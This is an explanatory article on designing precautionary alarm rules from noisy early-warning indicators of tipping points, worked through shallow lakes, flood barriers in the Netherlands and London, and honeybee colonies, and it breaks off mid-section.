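# Designing a precautionary trigger from noisy tipping-point indicators

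## Tipping points, warning indicators and triggers

A precautionary trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts protective action when warning indicators reach a set level. These rules suit systems that can change abruptly and are hard to change back, such as fisheries, ice sheets, ocean currents and banking systems. Bank regulators already use one to decide when banks must hold extra capital. The loss of human control over systems run by AI is a newer candidate for such a rule, and a harder one because there are no past cases to calibrate it on. In each setting, the trigger must start action early enough for it to work. Because the indicators are noisy, any rule will sometimes start action unnecessarily and sometimes start it too late.

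Most of the theory comes from ecology and climate science, and its standard example is a shallow lake.

### A lake that turned

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands covers about 3,050 hectares and has a mean depth of 1.5 meters. In the early 1960s its water was clear to the bottom, where stoneworts, a kind of underwater plant, grew in meadows. Sewage works and farm streams then carried phosphorus into the lake. By the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone and the water was turbid, with blooms of cyanobacteria all year round. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues traced the lake's recovery in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. In 1979 managers cut the phosphorus inflow from more than 3 grams per square meter a year to about 1. Phosphorus and algae in the lake fell promptly, but the water stayed murky. The plants had disappeared at phosphorus levels above 0.20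 milligrams per liter and came back only below 0.10. The whole lake was clear again in 1996, seventeen years after the cut.

The delay comes from feedback, a loop in which the effect of a change acts back on its cause. In clear water, light reaches the plants, and the plants keep the water clear by holding down sediment, competing with algae for nutrients and sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. In turbid water, algae shade out the plants, and without plants the wind and bottom-feeding fish stir up mud, which keeps new plants from growing. Ibelings and colleagues attribute the slow recovery of Lake Veluwe mainly to wind and a fish called bream stirring up the mud, and much less to phosphorus leaking back out of the lake bed. The lake cleared fully after commercial fishing had cut the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

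Between roughly 0.10 and 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per liter, the lake had two stable states, and its history determined which one it was in. Ecologists call this dependence on history hysteresis. A tipping point is a level of stress beyond which a system's own feedbacks move it into a different state. Here the stress was phosphorus, and the tipping point as phosphorus rose was near 0.20. Lowering it back to 0.19 after that would not have cleared the lake, because the feedbacks of the turbid state would have kept it turbid.

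Lake Veluwe may not be typical. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, compared records from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the northeastern United States with simulated data for lakes with and without two stable states. The records matched the simulations without two stable states. When the data were averaged over five years, nutrients explained more than 80 percent of the variation in chlorophyll, the usual measure of algae. This is strong evidence that algae do not generally have two stable states. It bears less on lakes like Veluwe, where chlorophyll did fall with phosphorus and mud kept the water turbid. Ibelings and colleagues concede that even there, field data alone cannot establish cause and effect.

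It is worth checking that a system has a tipping point before building an alarm for one. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) begin their study of honeybee colonies, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, with this check. They note that several well-known "regime shifts" in ecology and climate science may not have been critical transitions.

### Tipping point, point of no return, trigger value

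The difference between a tipping point and a point of no return matters a great deal to someone designing an alarm, but people often treat the two as the same. Proverbio and colleagues, for example, describe tipping points as "points of no return".

The point of no return is the last moment at which available action can still prevent or reverse the transition. It can come after the tipping point. A system pushed past its tipping point takes time to move, and if the stress drops back soon enough the system returns to where it was. Ritchie (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how much leeway this gives. In the notation of Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, an overshoot is safe when

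σ M D² < 16,

where M is how far the stress exceeds the tipping point at its peak, D is how long it stays above, and σ is a constant of the system. Because D enters as a square, staying above for twice as long cuts the tolerable excess to a quarter. The rule holds only for small, slow overshoots, and using it requires knowing σ. Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2008), in *Target Atmospheric CO2*, drew the same distinction for the climate, between a "tipping level" and a "point of no return". They argued that carbon dioxide, then at 385 parts per million, had to come down to 350 or less, and that irreversible damage was possible unless the overshoot was brief.

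The point of no return can also come before the tipping point when action is slow. Suppose phosphorus in a lake is rising by 0.01 milligrams per liter each year toward a tipping point of 0.20, and the only remedy is a treatment plant that takes five years to build. The plant must be ordered by the time phosphorus reaches 0.15 milligrams per liter. A faster remedy would push back this deadline without changing the tipping point.

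Fast-moving stress can also leave too little time to prevent a collapse. In *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019) modeled plants and the herbivores that eat them, and tested whether reversing environmental changes of different sizes and speeds would save the herbivores. Reversal worked for some combinations of size and speed, but in others the collapse began before the stress peaked and reversal made no difference. In some simplified models, they also found cases where the reversal itself set off the transition.

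People choose the trigger value, which is the level of an indicator, or of an estimated probability, at which the alarm sounds. In the treatment-plant example, a trigger value of 0.12 would give three years of lead time, which is the time between the alarm and the point of no return. The trigger is the whole rule, which consists of the indicators, the trigger value and the action that follows.

That example assumes that somebody knows where the tipping point is. Usually nobody does, so researchers have put much work into indicators that might show one approaching even if its location is unknown.

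### Critical slowing down

An indicator is a measured quantity expected to change as a system nears a tipping point. The best-studied indicators are based on critical slowing down, in which many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near certain tipping points. The usual analogy is a ball in a bowl, which takes longer to roll back after a nudge as the bowl gets shallower.

Let y be the system's distance from its stable state. After a small disturbance, y shrinks in proportion to itself:

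dy/dt = −k y, so y(t) = y(0) e^(−kt).

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, uses a minimal model to show why the recovery rate, k, falls as a system nears a tipping point. Let the state x change at the rate c(x − p)(x − q), with c positive and p below q. The state p is stable and q is unstable. If x starts in the safe zone between p and q, it returns to p, but if it starts above q, it grows without limit. Close to p, the recovery rate is k = c(q − p), which is proportional to the width of the safe zone. As stress brings p and q together, k falls to zero. In more realistic models the relation is not exactly proportional, but k still falls as the safe zone narrows.

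Nobody can see k directly in most systems. What people have is a series of readings taken at some interval dt, with random shocks disturbing the system all the while. If one shock of variance s² arrives per interval, each reading is what remains of the previous deviation plus the new shock:

y(next) = a·y(now) + shock, with a = e^(−k dt).

The number a is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the one before it. For the variance V of the readings, note that the new shock is independent of the old deviation, so V = a²V + s². Rearranged, this gives

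V = s²/(1 − a²).

When k falls toward zero, a rises toward 1 and V grows without limit. With dt = 1 the numbers run as follows.

| Recovery rate k | Autocorrelation a | Variance, in units of s² | Variance relative to k = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.16 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.03 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.52 | 4.8 |

Most of the rise in variance comes late. When k has halved, variance is up by only 40 percent, while autocorrelation has already covered a good part of its range. The 4.8-fold rise in variance assumes that shocks arrive once per interval. If they act continuously, variance is proportional to 1/k, and the same fall in k raises it tenfold.

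Scheffer and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulated population under harvesting. With light harvesting, the correlation between successive states was 0.76 and the standard deviation was 0.016. With harvesting near the critical level, the correlation was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.091.

Analysts use autocorrelation or variance, computed over a moving window of recent data, as a warning indicator. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) removed the slow trend from the data, then used windows half as long as the record. They summarized the indicator's rise with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

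The variance V depends on s² as well as on k, so larger shocks raise it even if the system is as stable as before. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, think many ecological monitoring programs already have this problem because the weather is becoming more variable. A change of measuring instrument can have a similar effect. Autocorrelation is safer because a = e^(−k dt) does not depend on s, but it can also mislead if the shocks become correlated from one interval to the next.

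### Transitions that give no such signal

Critical slowing down belongs to one kind of tipping, in which stress builds up gradually and wears away the stability of the current state. Some transitions happen differently:

- A sudden shock, such as a megafire in a forest, can throw a system straight into another state, with nothing beforehand to measure.
- A chance jump occurs when ordinary random fluctuations happen to add up and carry the system over the boundary, although its recovery rate has not changed.
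- Stress that changes too fast can leave a system behind its own moving stable state, as when the herbivores modeled by O'Keeffe and Wieczorek thrive if plant growth increases slowly and die out if it increases quickly.

Reviewers do not fully agree about that last mechanism. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes expect no slowing down before it, while Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, allow that some early warning is possible. Dakos and colleagues also point out that real cases tend to be mixtures, in which stress brings the system close to the tipping point and noise then pushes it over before it reaches that point. A designer should therefore expect some transitions to come earlier than the slowing down would suggest.

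Slowing down also precedes some smooth, harmless changes, so it can raise a false alarm. In some models, recovery gets faster before a collapse, so variance and autocorrelation fall. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore advise testing for both increases and decreases unless a model of the particular system predicts which to expect.

### Hits, false alarms and the ROC curve

A rising indicator is some evidence of an approaching transition, but not proof. In the hive-temperature records of Proverbio and colleagues, slowing-down trends poorly distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. Judging a trigger therefore requires counting how often it is right and wrong, both when a transition is coming and when none is.

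Take an invented indicator. In safe periods its readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When a transition is approaching, they follow the same curve with its mean shifted up to 1.5. Suppose somebody watches 1,000 periods, 20 of which contain a real approach, and sets the trigger value at 1.0. On average the results are these:

| | Transition approaching (20 periods) | No transition approaching (980 periods) |
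|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit: 14 | False alarm: 156 |
| No alarm | Missed transition: 6 | Correct silence: 824 |

The hit rate, here 69 percent, is the share of real approaches to a tipping point that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, here 16 percent, is the share of safe periods that also set it off. An alarm that sounds too late to act on counts as a missed transition.

At those rates, only 14 of the 170 alarms are correct, or about 8 percent, because the base rate is only 2 percent. The base rate is how often a transition approaches in the class of situations watched, before anyone reads an indicator. If half of all periods contained an approach, 81 percent of alarms from the same indicator and trigger value would be correct. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reading is if a transition is approaching than if it is not. For an alarm here, it is 0.69/0.16, or about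 4.3. Multiplying the odds before the alarm, 1 to 49, by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 11 after it.

The trigger value of 1.0 was arbitrary. Moving it gives a different pair of rates each time:

| Trigger value | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits out of 20 | False alarms out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 31% | 2% | 6 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 10 | 65 |
| 1.0 | 69% | 16% | 14 | 156 |
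| 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 17 | 302 |
| 0.0 | 93% | 50% | 19 | 490 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible trigger value. It starts at the bottom left, where the trigger value is so high that the alarm never sounds, and ends at the top right, where the alarm always sounds. The curve for a useless indicator is a straight diagonal between those corners, while the curve for a good one bows toward the top left. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. For the invented indicator it is 0.86, meaning that a randomly chosen approach to a tipping point has an 86 percent chance of showing a higher reading than a randomly chosen safe period.

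The area under the curve summarises the indicator's performance over all trigger values, but a working alarm uses only one. As the trigger value is lowered, each extra hit brings more false alarms. Lowering it from 2.0 to 1.5 adds 4 hits and 43 false alarms, whereas lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 adds 3 hits and 146 false alarms. Only a better indicator or more data can raise the curve itself. The choice of trigger value depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms.

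A ROC curve does not by itself show lead time, which also depends on the trigger value. Suppose that a lake's recovery rate, measured from weekly readings, falls from 1.0 by 0.05 each year, and that the point of no return is at year 15. By the slowing-down table, autocorrelation reaches 0.61 around year 10 and 0.82 in year 16, so an alarm set at 0.61 sounds about five years before the point of no return, while one set at 0.82 sounds a year too late. But an autocorrelation estimated from 50 weekly readings has a sampling error of about 0.13. In a healthy lake, whose true value stays at 0.37, the estimate will exceed 0.61 by chance in roughly one window out of thirty, and will almost never exceed 0.82. The designer therefore has to weigh the longer lead time and additional hits from a lower trigger value against the additional false alarms.

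## Working back from the point of no return to a deadline for action

An alarm is useful only if people can finish what it sets in motion before the system fails. A designer therefore starts from the expected date of failure and counts back through everything that has to happen after the first reading at the trigger value:

- **Confirming the reading.** A single high value may be noise, so somebody waits for more data. Averaging adds a delay of its own: if a quantity climbs steadily, its average over the past 20 years equals its true value about ten years ago.
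- **Deciding.** Officials consult, vote and find the money.
- **Carrying out the action.** A large flood barrier can take decades to build, while bank regulators give banks up to 12 months' notice of a higher capital buffer.
- **Waiting for the system to respond.** Lake Veluwe took seventeen years to clear after managers cut its phosphorus inflow. A flood barrier works the first time it closes.

The response time is the total time needed to confirm the warning, decide what to do, carry out the action and let the system respond. Flood planners often call this total "lead time". Here, lead time ends at the point of no return, when there is just enough time left for the last two steps, so it has to cover only the first two.

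The general rule for placing the alarm is:

trigger value = critical level − expected movement during the response time − margin for error.

The critical level is the level at which the protection fails or the system tips.

### A barrier that fails at 50 centimeters

A hypothetical flood barrier fails once the sea has risen 50 cm above its present level, and a replacement takes 25 years to build. If the sea rises 8 mm a year, it will rise 20 cm during construction, so the trigger value is 30 cm. At 16 mm a year, it will rise 40 cm, so the trigger value is 10 cm.

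Those two figures assume that nobody needs any time to confirm the reading or decide what to do. They are really the points of no return, and an alarm that sounds there gives a lead time of zero. Suppose that confirming takes four years and deciding takes three, for a response time of 32 years. With no margin for error, the figures become:

| Speed of rise | Point of no return | Trigger value | Years from now to the alarm |
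|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm a year | 40 cm | 37.2 cm | 93.0 |
| 8 mm a year | 30 cm | 24.4 cm | 30.5 |
| 12 mm a year | 20 cm | 11.6 cm | 9.7 |
| 16 mm a year | 10 cm | −1.2 cm | −0.8 |

At 16 mm a year, the alarm should have sounded about nine months ago.

A trigger based on level alone is dangerous here. If the designer sets it at 24.4 cm, expecting a rise of 8 mm a year, and the sea then rises at 16 mm a year, the alarm will sound 16 years before failure, half the time needed. The trigger also has to use the rate of rise. One way is to divide the remaining distance to the critical level by the present rate, and sound the alarm when the result falls to 32 years.

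Even a trigger value of 24.4 cm is too late if the rise is accelerating. If the speed v grows by c each year, the expected movement over a response time L is vL + cL²/2. If the sea starts out rising 8 mm a year and that rate grows by 0.2 mm a year each year, it rises 35.8 cm in 32 years instead of 25.6 cm, and the trigger value drops to 14.2 cm.

The margin for error has to cover mistakes in all of these numbers. Suppose the estimated speed of 8 mm a year has a standard error of 2 mm, which amounts to 6.4 cm over 32 years, and the construction schedule has a standard deviation of five years, which amounts to 4 cm. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(6.4² + 4²), or about 7.5 cm. Using that as the margin lowers the trigger value to about 17 cm and, if the errors follow a bell curve, still leaves a one in six chance of finishing late. Doubling the margin cuts the chance to about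 one in forty but lowers the trigger value to 9 cm, less than a fifth of the rise that would cause failure.

### Adaptive pathways

Flood planners work backward in this way when they use adaptive pathways, which are plans where each action takes over when the one before it no longer suffices. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) explain how to attach indicators to such a plan in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*. They start from an "adaptation tipping point", where an action stops meeting its objectives. Despite its name, this point need not involve any feedback, so the 50 cm at which the invented barrier fails would qualify. They then count back to a "decision node", the latest moment at which people can start the next action without a gap in protection.

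Each option has its own decision node, because each takes a different time to put in place. An option that builds on earlier work can wait longer than one that starts from nothing or requires removing old structures first. Missing a decision node is less final than losing a lake or an ice sheet, but protection falls below the agreed standard and people are exposed until the new works are ready.

Haasnoot and colleagues point out that measures close to the cause, such as global sea level, tend to show a trend sooner than measures of harm, such as flood damage, which depend on many other things. But officials are more likely to act on flood damage because they are accountable for it. Trends in extreme events are also hard to detect because the events are rare. A river's average summer flow can be used in place of its floods if the two change together in climate scenarios.

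They also suggest requiring stronger evidence for larger commitments. A trend that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time counts as a strong signal, and one that would arise up to 25 percent of the time counts as a weak one. A weak signal is enough to start research or preparations. For flood defenses that take 20 to 30 years to build, they think a weak signal may be enough to start construction if projections agree with it and the risk of waiting is high.

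### The Dutch Delta Programme

The authors developed this method for the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for protection against floods and drought. A Signal Group of ten experts watches for developments that should change the plan. Its main indicators, as of 2018, were these:

| Development | Main indicators | Supporting indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | Projected rise on the Dutch coast by 2050, 2100 and 2200; sand added to the coast each year; closures of storm surge barriers; winter days when Lake IJssel cannot drain | Measured global sea level; area of tidal flats; frequency of north-westerly storms |
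| River flow | Projected extreme high and low flows of the Rhine and Meuse | Average summer flow; extremes in ten north-west European rivers |
| Drought | Largest rainfall deficit of the year | Groundwater levels; drought damage; sprinklers installed |
| Salt intrusion | How often and how long freshwater intakes stop | Highest salinity at the intakes |
| Heavy rain | Frequency and intensity of extreme rainfall | Estimated damage |
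| Heat | Days above 30°C and nights above 20°C | Deaths in hot periods |
| Land use and population | Projections to 2050 | |

The list has no trigger values. The programme treated any detectable trend or change in frequency as a signal, without setting a minimum size in advance. It therefore had indicators and a plan that included later options, but not a trigger in the full sense.

The researchers generated many artificial weather records for a climate that warms by 4°C by 2100 to find out how soon some of these indicators would show a change. In half of the records, the rainfall deficit showed a significant trend by some time between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow did not show one until about 2035 to 2045. If planners waited for the river-flow signal before starting a 20-year water-storage project, they would finish between about 2055 and 2065. Whether that is soon enough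 depends on when the existing supply fails, so Haasnoot and colleagues hold that nobody can judge an indicator's timeliness by itself.

The Signal Group's initial screening produced early warnings of faster sea-level rise and heavier rain. By 2018 the sea-level warning had led to more research, but it had not changed the plan or sped it up. That may have been a reasonable response to a weak signal. But *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* (Hermans, de Winter and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of 22 scientists and policymakers in the Netherlands, reports that long-term decisions often stall because people are waiting for the uncertainty to shrink, and that some of it may not shrink for decades. This waiting reduces the time left to respond, even if the schedule doesn't account for it.

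### The Thames Estuary

London has a clearer case of an indicator changing a plan. The Thames Barrier and the walls and embankments around it protect more than 1.4 million people. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, published a long-term plan called Thames Estuary 2100. The plan tracks ten indicators to help determine when to raise defenses and when to build a new barrier. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) lists sea level first.

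The most useful number has been how often the Thames Barrier closes. Each closure takes time away from maintenance, so a barrier that closes too often becomes less reliable. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* (Brand and Haigh) puts the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* (Rosanes) reports 50 closures in the single winter season of 2013–14, out of just over 221 since 1982. A trigger that responded to one year's count instead of the average would have gone off that winter.

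Brand and Haigh's team simulated future closures many times, varying sea level, storm surges, tidal cycles, river flow and forecast accuracy. Their projections led the agency to bring forward the date for raising the defenses upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls upstream let the operators leave the barrier open for higher tides. The agency thus moved a deadline in response to a signal, but the signal was a projected number of closures, not a measured one.

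The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records other changes that came from the time budget. The agency now allows 10 to 15 years, instead of five, to plan the upgrades downstream of the barrier. The upgrades are still due by 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of 2035. This earlier start does not depend on faster sea-level rise. The agency also brought forward its decision on the future of the barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave time for planning and approval. The chosen option has to be working by 2070, which gives a response time of 30 years.

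The plan may already be unable to meet that date. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it was closing more often than they had expected. A new one could take 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. With a 30-year build, work would have to start between 2020 and 2030. If the decision came in 2040, the new barrier would be 10 to 20 years late. Publicly, the agency said only that it was "actively assessing options", including replacement.

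Rosanes also cites a projection from the same Financial Times report that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035. If that figure is an average, the barrier will reach its maintenance limit 15 years before the deadline for the higher walls meant to relieve it. Rosanes adds that some people inside the agency doubt the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part.

### Testing a trigger value before relying on it

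Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, show how planners can test a trigger value by simulation instead of waiting for a flood. Their case is the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometer dam that separates Lake IJssel from the Wadden Sea. The plan they study would strengthen the dam if its yearly chance of failure rose to 1 in 5,000, which either faster sea-level rise or stronger storm surges could cause. If the chance fell to 1 in 12,000, engineers would remove part of the outer dam and use the space for nature.

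They calculated hit rates and false-alarm rates for a range of trigger values. An indicator based on the average speed of sea-level rise over ten years detected faster rise almost perfectly, but it barely distinguished stronger storm surges from present conditions. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, worked for both. When they added up the costs of false alarms and misses, the best trigger values for this second indicator were between 2.3 and 2.6 meters.

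With the same indicator, no trigger value could reliably detect that the dam had become safer than necessary without also giving many false alarms. Adding data from four neighboring stations helped but left a real chance of error, and the calculation treated the stations as independent. A storm that raises the water at one station probably raises it at the next, so the true gain would be smaller than calculated.

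The favorable result also has a limitation, because Raso and colleagues calculate the hit rate for a dam that has already reached its adaptation tipping point. An alarm that becomes reliable only then is late by the whole response time. A designer who uses the method should run it for the conditions expected when the alarm has to sound, which may be decades earlier. Those conditions will differ less from today's, so the change will be harder to detect.

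### Crossing a tipping point briefly

A system can sometimes be saved even after a late alarm, because under Ritchie's rule an overshoot of peak size M and duration D does not cause tipping as long as σMD² < 16. The constant σ depends on the recovery rate, which falls during critical slowing down.

Near the commonest kind of tipping point, the state x of the system follows

dx/dt = αr + βx²,

where r is how far the stress exceeds the tipping point, x is measured from the state at which the system tips, and α and β are positive constants. When the stress is a distance δ below the tipping point, r = −δ and the stable state is x = −√(αδ/β). Small disturbances around it die away at the rate k = 2√(αβδ). Squaring this gives k² = 4αβδ. The constant σ is 4αβ, so

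σ = k²/δ.

The number 16 comes from the borderline case between returning and tipping. If the stress rises and falls along a parabola, r = M(1 − 4t²/D²), with its peak at time zero, the state on the borderline moves at a constant speed w, so x = wt. Substituting this into the equation gives w = αM and βw² = 4αM/D². Together these require αβMD² = 4, or σMD² = 16. With a smaller or shorter overshoot, the system returns to where it was.

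If T = 1/k is the recovery time, measured when the stress was δ below the tipping point, the rule becomes

D < 4T√(δ/M).

An overshoot as large as δ is therefore safe if it lasts less than four recovery times. Suppose a lake recovers from disturbances in three months when its phosphorus is 0.02 milligrams per liter below the tipping point. Phosphorus can safely exceed the tipping point by 0.01 milligrams per liter for up to 1.4 years. If the recovery time is really one month, the limit is less than six months. Slow systems such as ice sheets can tolerate much longer overshoots than fast ones.

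Building this allowance into a trigger would be unwise without good knowledge of the system's time scale. For example, a weekly autocorrelation of 0.82 estimated from 50 readings has a standard error of about 0.08, so the recovery rate could easily be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30 a week. The tolerable excess depends on the square of that rate, so it differs about eightfold between the two ends of that range. The formula also requires δ, which means knowing where the tipping point is. It leaves out random shocks, which can tip a system during an otherwise safe overshoot.

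Response time also limits how short an overshoot can be. If a treatment plant takes five years to build and managers order it when phosphorus crosses the tipping point, the overshoot will last at least five years, far longer than the 1.4 years allowed. Relying on a brief overshoot is realistic mainly where people can reduce the stress quickly or where the system moves very slowly.

### When the response takes longer than the warning

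Sometimes no trigger value works, because the alarm would have to sound before anyone could tell a real approach to the tipping point from noise in the indicator, as with the hypothetical barrier at 16 mm a year. Better data may help, but the designer should not let the deadline pass while looking for a more sophisticated alarm.

The simplest answer is to act now. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that waiting for a signal can be too risky when flood defenses take a long time to build and their failure would do great harm. Raso and colleagues use fixed measures, chosen to work across many possible futures, when no trigger value keeps both kinds of error acceptably low. Acting now has the same effect as setting the trigger value so low that the alarm always sounds. It avoids missed transitions if there is still time, but people pay the full cost even if the threat never arrives. That cost is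 easier to accept for measures that are useful anyway or can start small.

Shortening the response time can make a trigger workable again. Suppose that 10 of the invented barrier's 25 years go on design, permits and buying land, and that its owner does this work in advance. The response time falls from 32 years to 22. At 16 mm a year, the trigger value then rises from below zero to 14.8 cm, and the owner has about nine years before the alarm is due. In London, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme* already includes some of this work, with land being set aside in the period up to 2035 for later flood defenses. Setting aside land costs far less than building a barrier, so weaker evidence can justify it.

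People can also raise the critical level. Higher river walls in London, for example, let the Thames Barrier stay open on more days, so the sea can rise further before closures reach 50 a year. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes the effect as keeping the barrier maintainable for longer.

The remaining option is to make the system easier to restore, which moves the point of no return later without improving the warning. Managers of a lake like Veluwe, where bream delayed the recovery, could keep bream numbers low from the start, so that if the water turned murky, a smaller cut in phosphorus might bring the plants back. This makes sense where people can tolerate the damaged state for some years during recovery, but it is of little use to a city whose flood barrier has failed.

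## Testing whether the indicators can give warning

An indicator can behave exactly as theory predicts and still be useless as an alarm. Proverbio and colleagues therefore separate three questions: whether the system can have a transition of the kind that critical slowing down precedes, whether the slowing down is detectable in the available data, and whether it distinguishes systems that go on to tip from those that do not. A designer should ask them in this order, because if the answer to one is no, there is no point in asking the rest.

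Their own case was the honeybee colony, which the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* can kill within one or two years. A thermometer in the hive can take readings day and night, so beekeepers might have time to act if slowing down appeared in the temperature record before collapse.

### Can the system have such a transition?

Proverbio and colleagues looked first at a single bee, using a published diagram of what affects its health. The diagram contains self-reinforcing feedbacks like those in Lake Veluwe. For example, pathogens weaken a bee's immune system, and a weaker immune system lets pathogens multiply. A bee's health could therefore, in principle, tip suddenly. But the only reliable way to measure a bee's health kills the bee, so nobody can track its health over time.

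They analyzed three published models of the whole colony, which track the bees working in the hive and the foragers outside it. In all three, the stable size of the colony shrinks as the death rate of foragers rises, and it reaches zero at a critical death rate. The transition is gentler than the one in Lake Veluwe, because the colony shrinks gradually to nothing instead of jumping to a distant state. Critical slowing down should still precede it, but the shrinking is itself a warning and is simpler to read.

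The indicators could give warning, at least in the models. The agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them are extensions of the third.

### Can anyone see the signal in the data?

Any autocorrelation computed from real data has a sampling error. For n readings of a system whose true lag-1 autocorrelation is a, the standard error is roughly

√((1 − a²)/n),

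an approximation that appears in the preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. With n = 50 and a = 0.5, it comes to 0.12. Suppose a lake's measured autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A lake that had not changed at all would give 0.6 or more in about one window out of five. If the baseline of 0.5 also comes from only 50 readings, the difference between the two windows has a standard error of 0.17, so a rise of 0.1 proves very little. For the rise to reach twice its standard error, each window would need about 560 readings, which is nearly 11 years of weekly measurements.

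Measuring more often helps less than one might expect. When readings are close together, a is about 1 − k dt, where k is the recovery rate and dt is the interval between readings. Then 1 − a² is about 2k dt, and a record of length T contains T/dt readings. Substituting both gives a standard error for a of dt√(2k/T), which corresponds to an error in k of √(2k/T). As a fraction of k, the error is

√(2/(kT)).

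The sampling interval dt drops out, so the precision of the estimate depends only on kT, the length of the record in recovery times. A record of 50 recovery times gives the recovery rate to within about 20 percent, however dense the sampling. To detect a halving of k at twice its standard error, the designer needs two windows of about that length, one before the change and one after. For a lake that recovers in three months, the two windows together require 25 years of data.

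The honeybee simulations showed the same limit. Proverbio and colleagues simulated a colony with random disturbances at ten forager death rates, from 0.25 to 0.35 a day, and tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose as the death rate increased. They allowed up to 10,000 days of data per run. The rise became statistically significant once each run lasted about 1,600 days, provided readings were taken more often than every 100 days. With 365-day runs, no sampling frequency gave a lasting signal, not even ten readings a day.

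The team notes that 1,600 days, or more than four years, is far too long for beekeeping. Each of the ten death rates had its own 1,600-day run, so a single colony passing through all ten would need about 44 years. The simulations also left out seasonal changes, which make the signal harder to see in a real hive.

An indicator can also drift smoothly up or down when nothing has changed, because successive moving windows share most of their data. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) show a simulated population that was stable, yet its autocorrelation rose with a Kendall's τ of 0.7. The standard significance test for τ assumes independent values, so when applied to overlapping windows it will find a "significant" trend in any large enough data set.

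### Does it separate systems that tip from those that do not?

The hive records came from a 2018 experiment in northern Italy with ten colonies in two apiaries 4 kilometers apart. Beekeepers treated five colonies against mites and left the other five to become infested. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the five infested ones collapsed. A probe in the middle of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November.

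Proverbio and colleagues removed the slow trend and computed variance and autocorrelation using only the data up to each date, as a beekeeper would have to. They then measured how steadily each indicator had risen, or, for the mean temperature, fallen. In many infested hives the variance and autocorrelation of the daily averages did rise, as the theory predicts. They often rose in healthy hives as well. The areas under the ROC curves were these:

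| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | not computed | 0.48 |

Only the plain mean did better than chance in both data sets. With four collapses and six survivals, an area under the curve of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.2 if each hive counts once, so none of these figures, including the 0.66, is clearly different from 0.5. The experiment therefore gives no grounds for relying on slowing down as a warning in hives, though it cannot show that the indicator is worthless there.

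The result looks worse when the indicator is used as an alarm. The team took the best indicator, the mean, chose the trigger value that worked best on these same hives, and required the reading to stay above it for five days. With daily averages, the alarm sounded in two of the four hives that collapsed and in all six that survived. With 20-minute readings, it sounded in all ten. Proverbio and colleagues still see some value in the alarm because it tended to sound further ahead of the autumn temperature drop in the infested hives, and a beekeeper might welcome even a poor warning if it came a month early. That may be right where the response is a cheap mite treatment, but a beekeeper who treated every hive in September would do just as well without measuring temperature.

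Several things probably contributed to the failure. Temperature followed colony strength only loosely. In some hives it held steady while bees were dying, and in others it fell while the colony was stable or growing. The random disturbances were correlated over time, which by itself makes temperature look slow to recover. Some of the sharpest jumps in the 20-minute indicators coincided with people handling the sensors in late September.

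Hives are a hard case for these indicators, but Boettiger and Hastings used simulations to test them under ideal conditions. They took three records of systems heading for a transition and fitted two models to each, one with a constant recovery rate and one in which the system slowly approached a tipping point. From each fitted model they generated 500 artificial records of the same length as the original. For each original record, they therefore had 500 simulated records that were safe and 500 that approached a tipping point, so they could count hits and false alarms directly.

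They compared the trend in variance over a moving window with a likelihood method that scores how much better the second model fits a record than the first.

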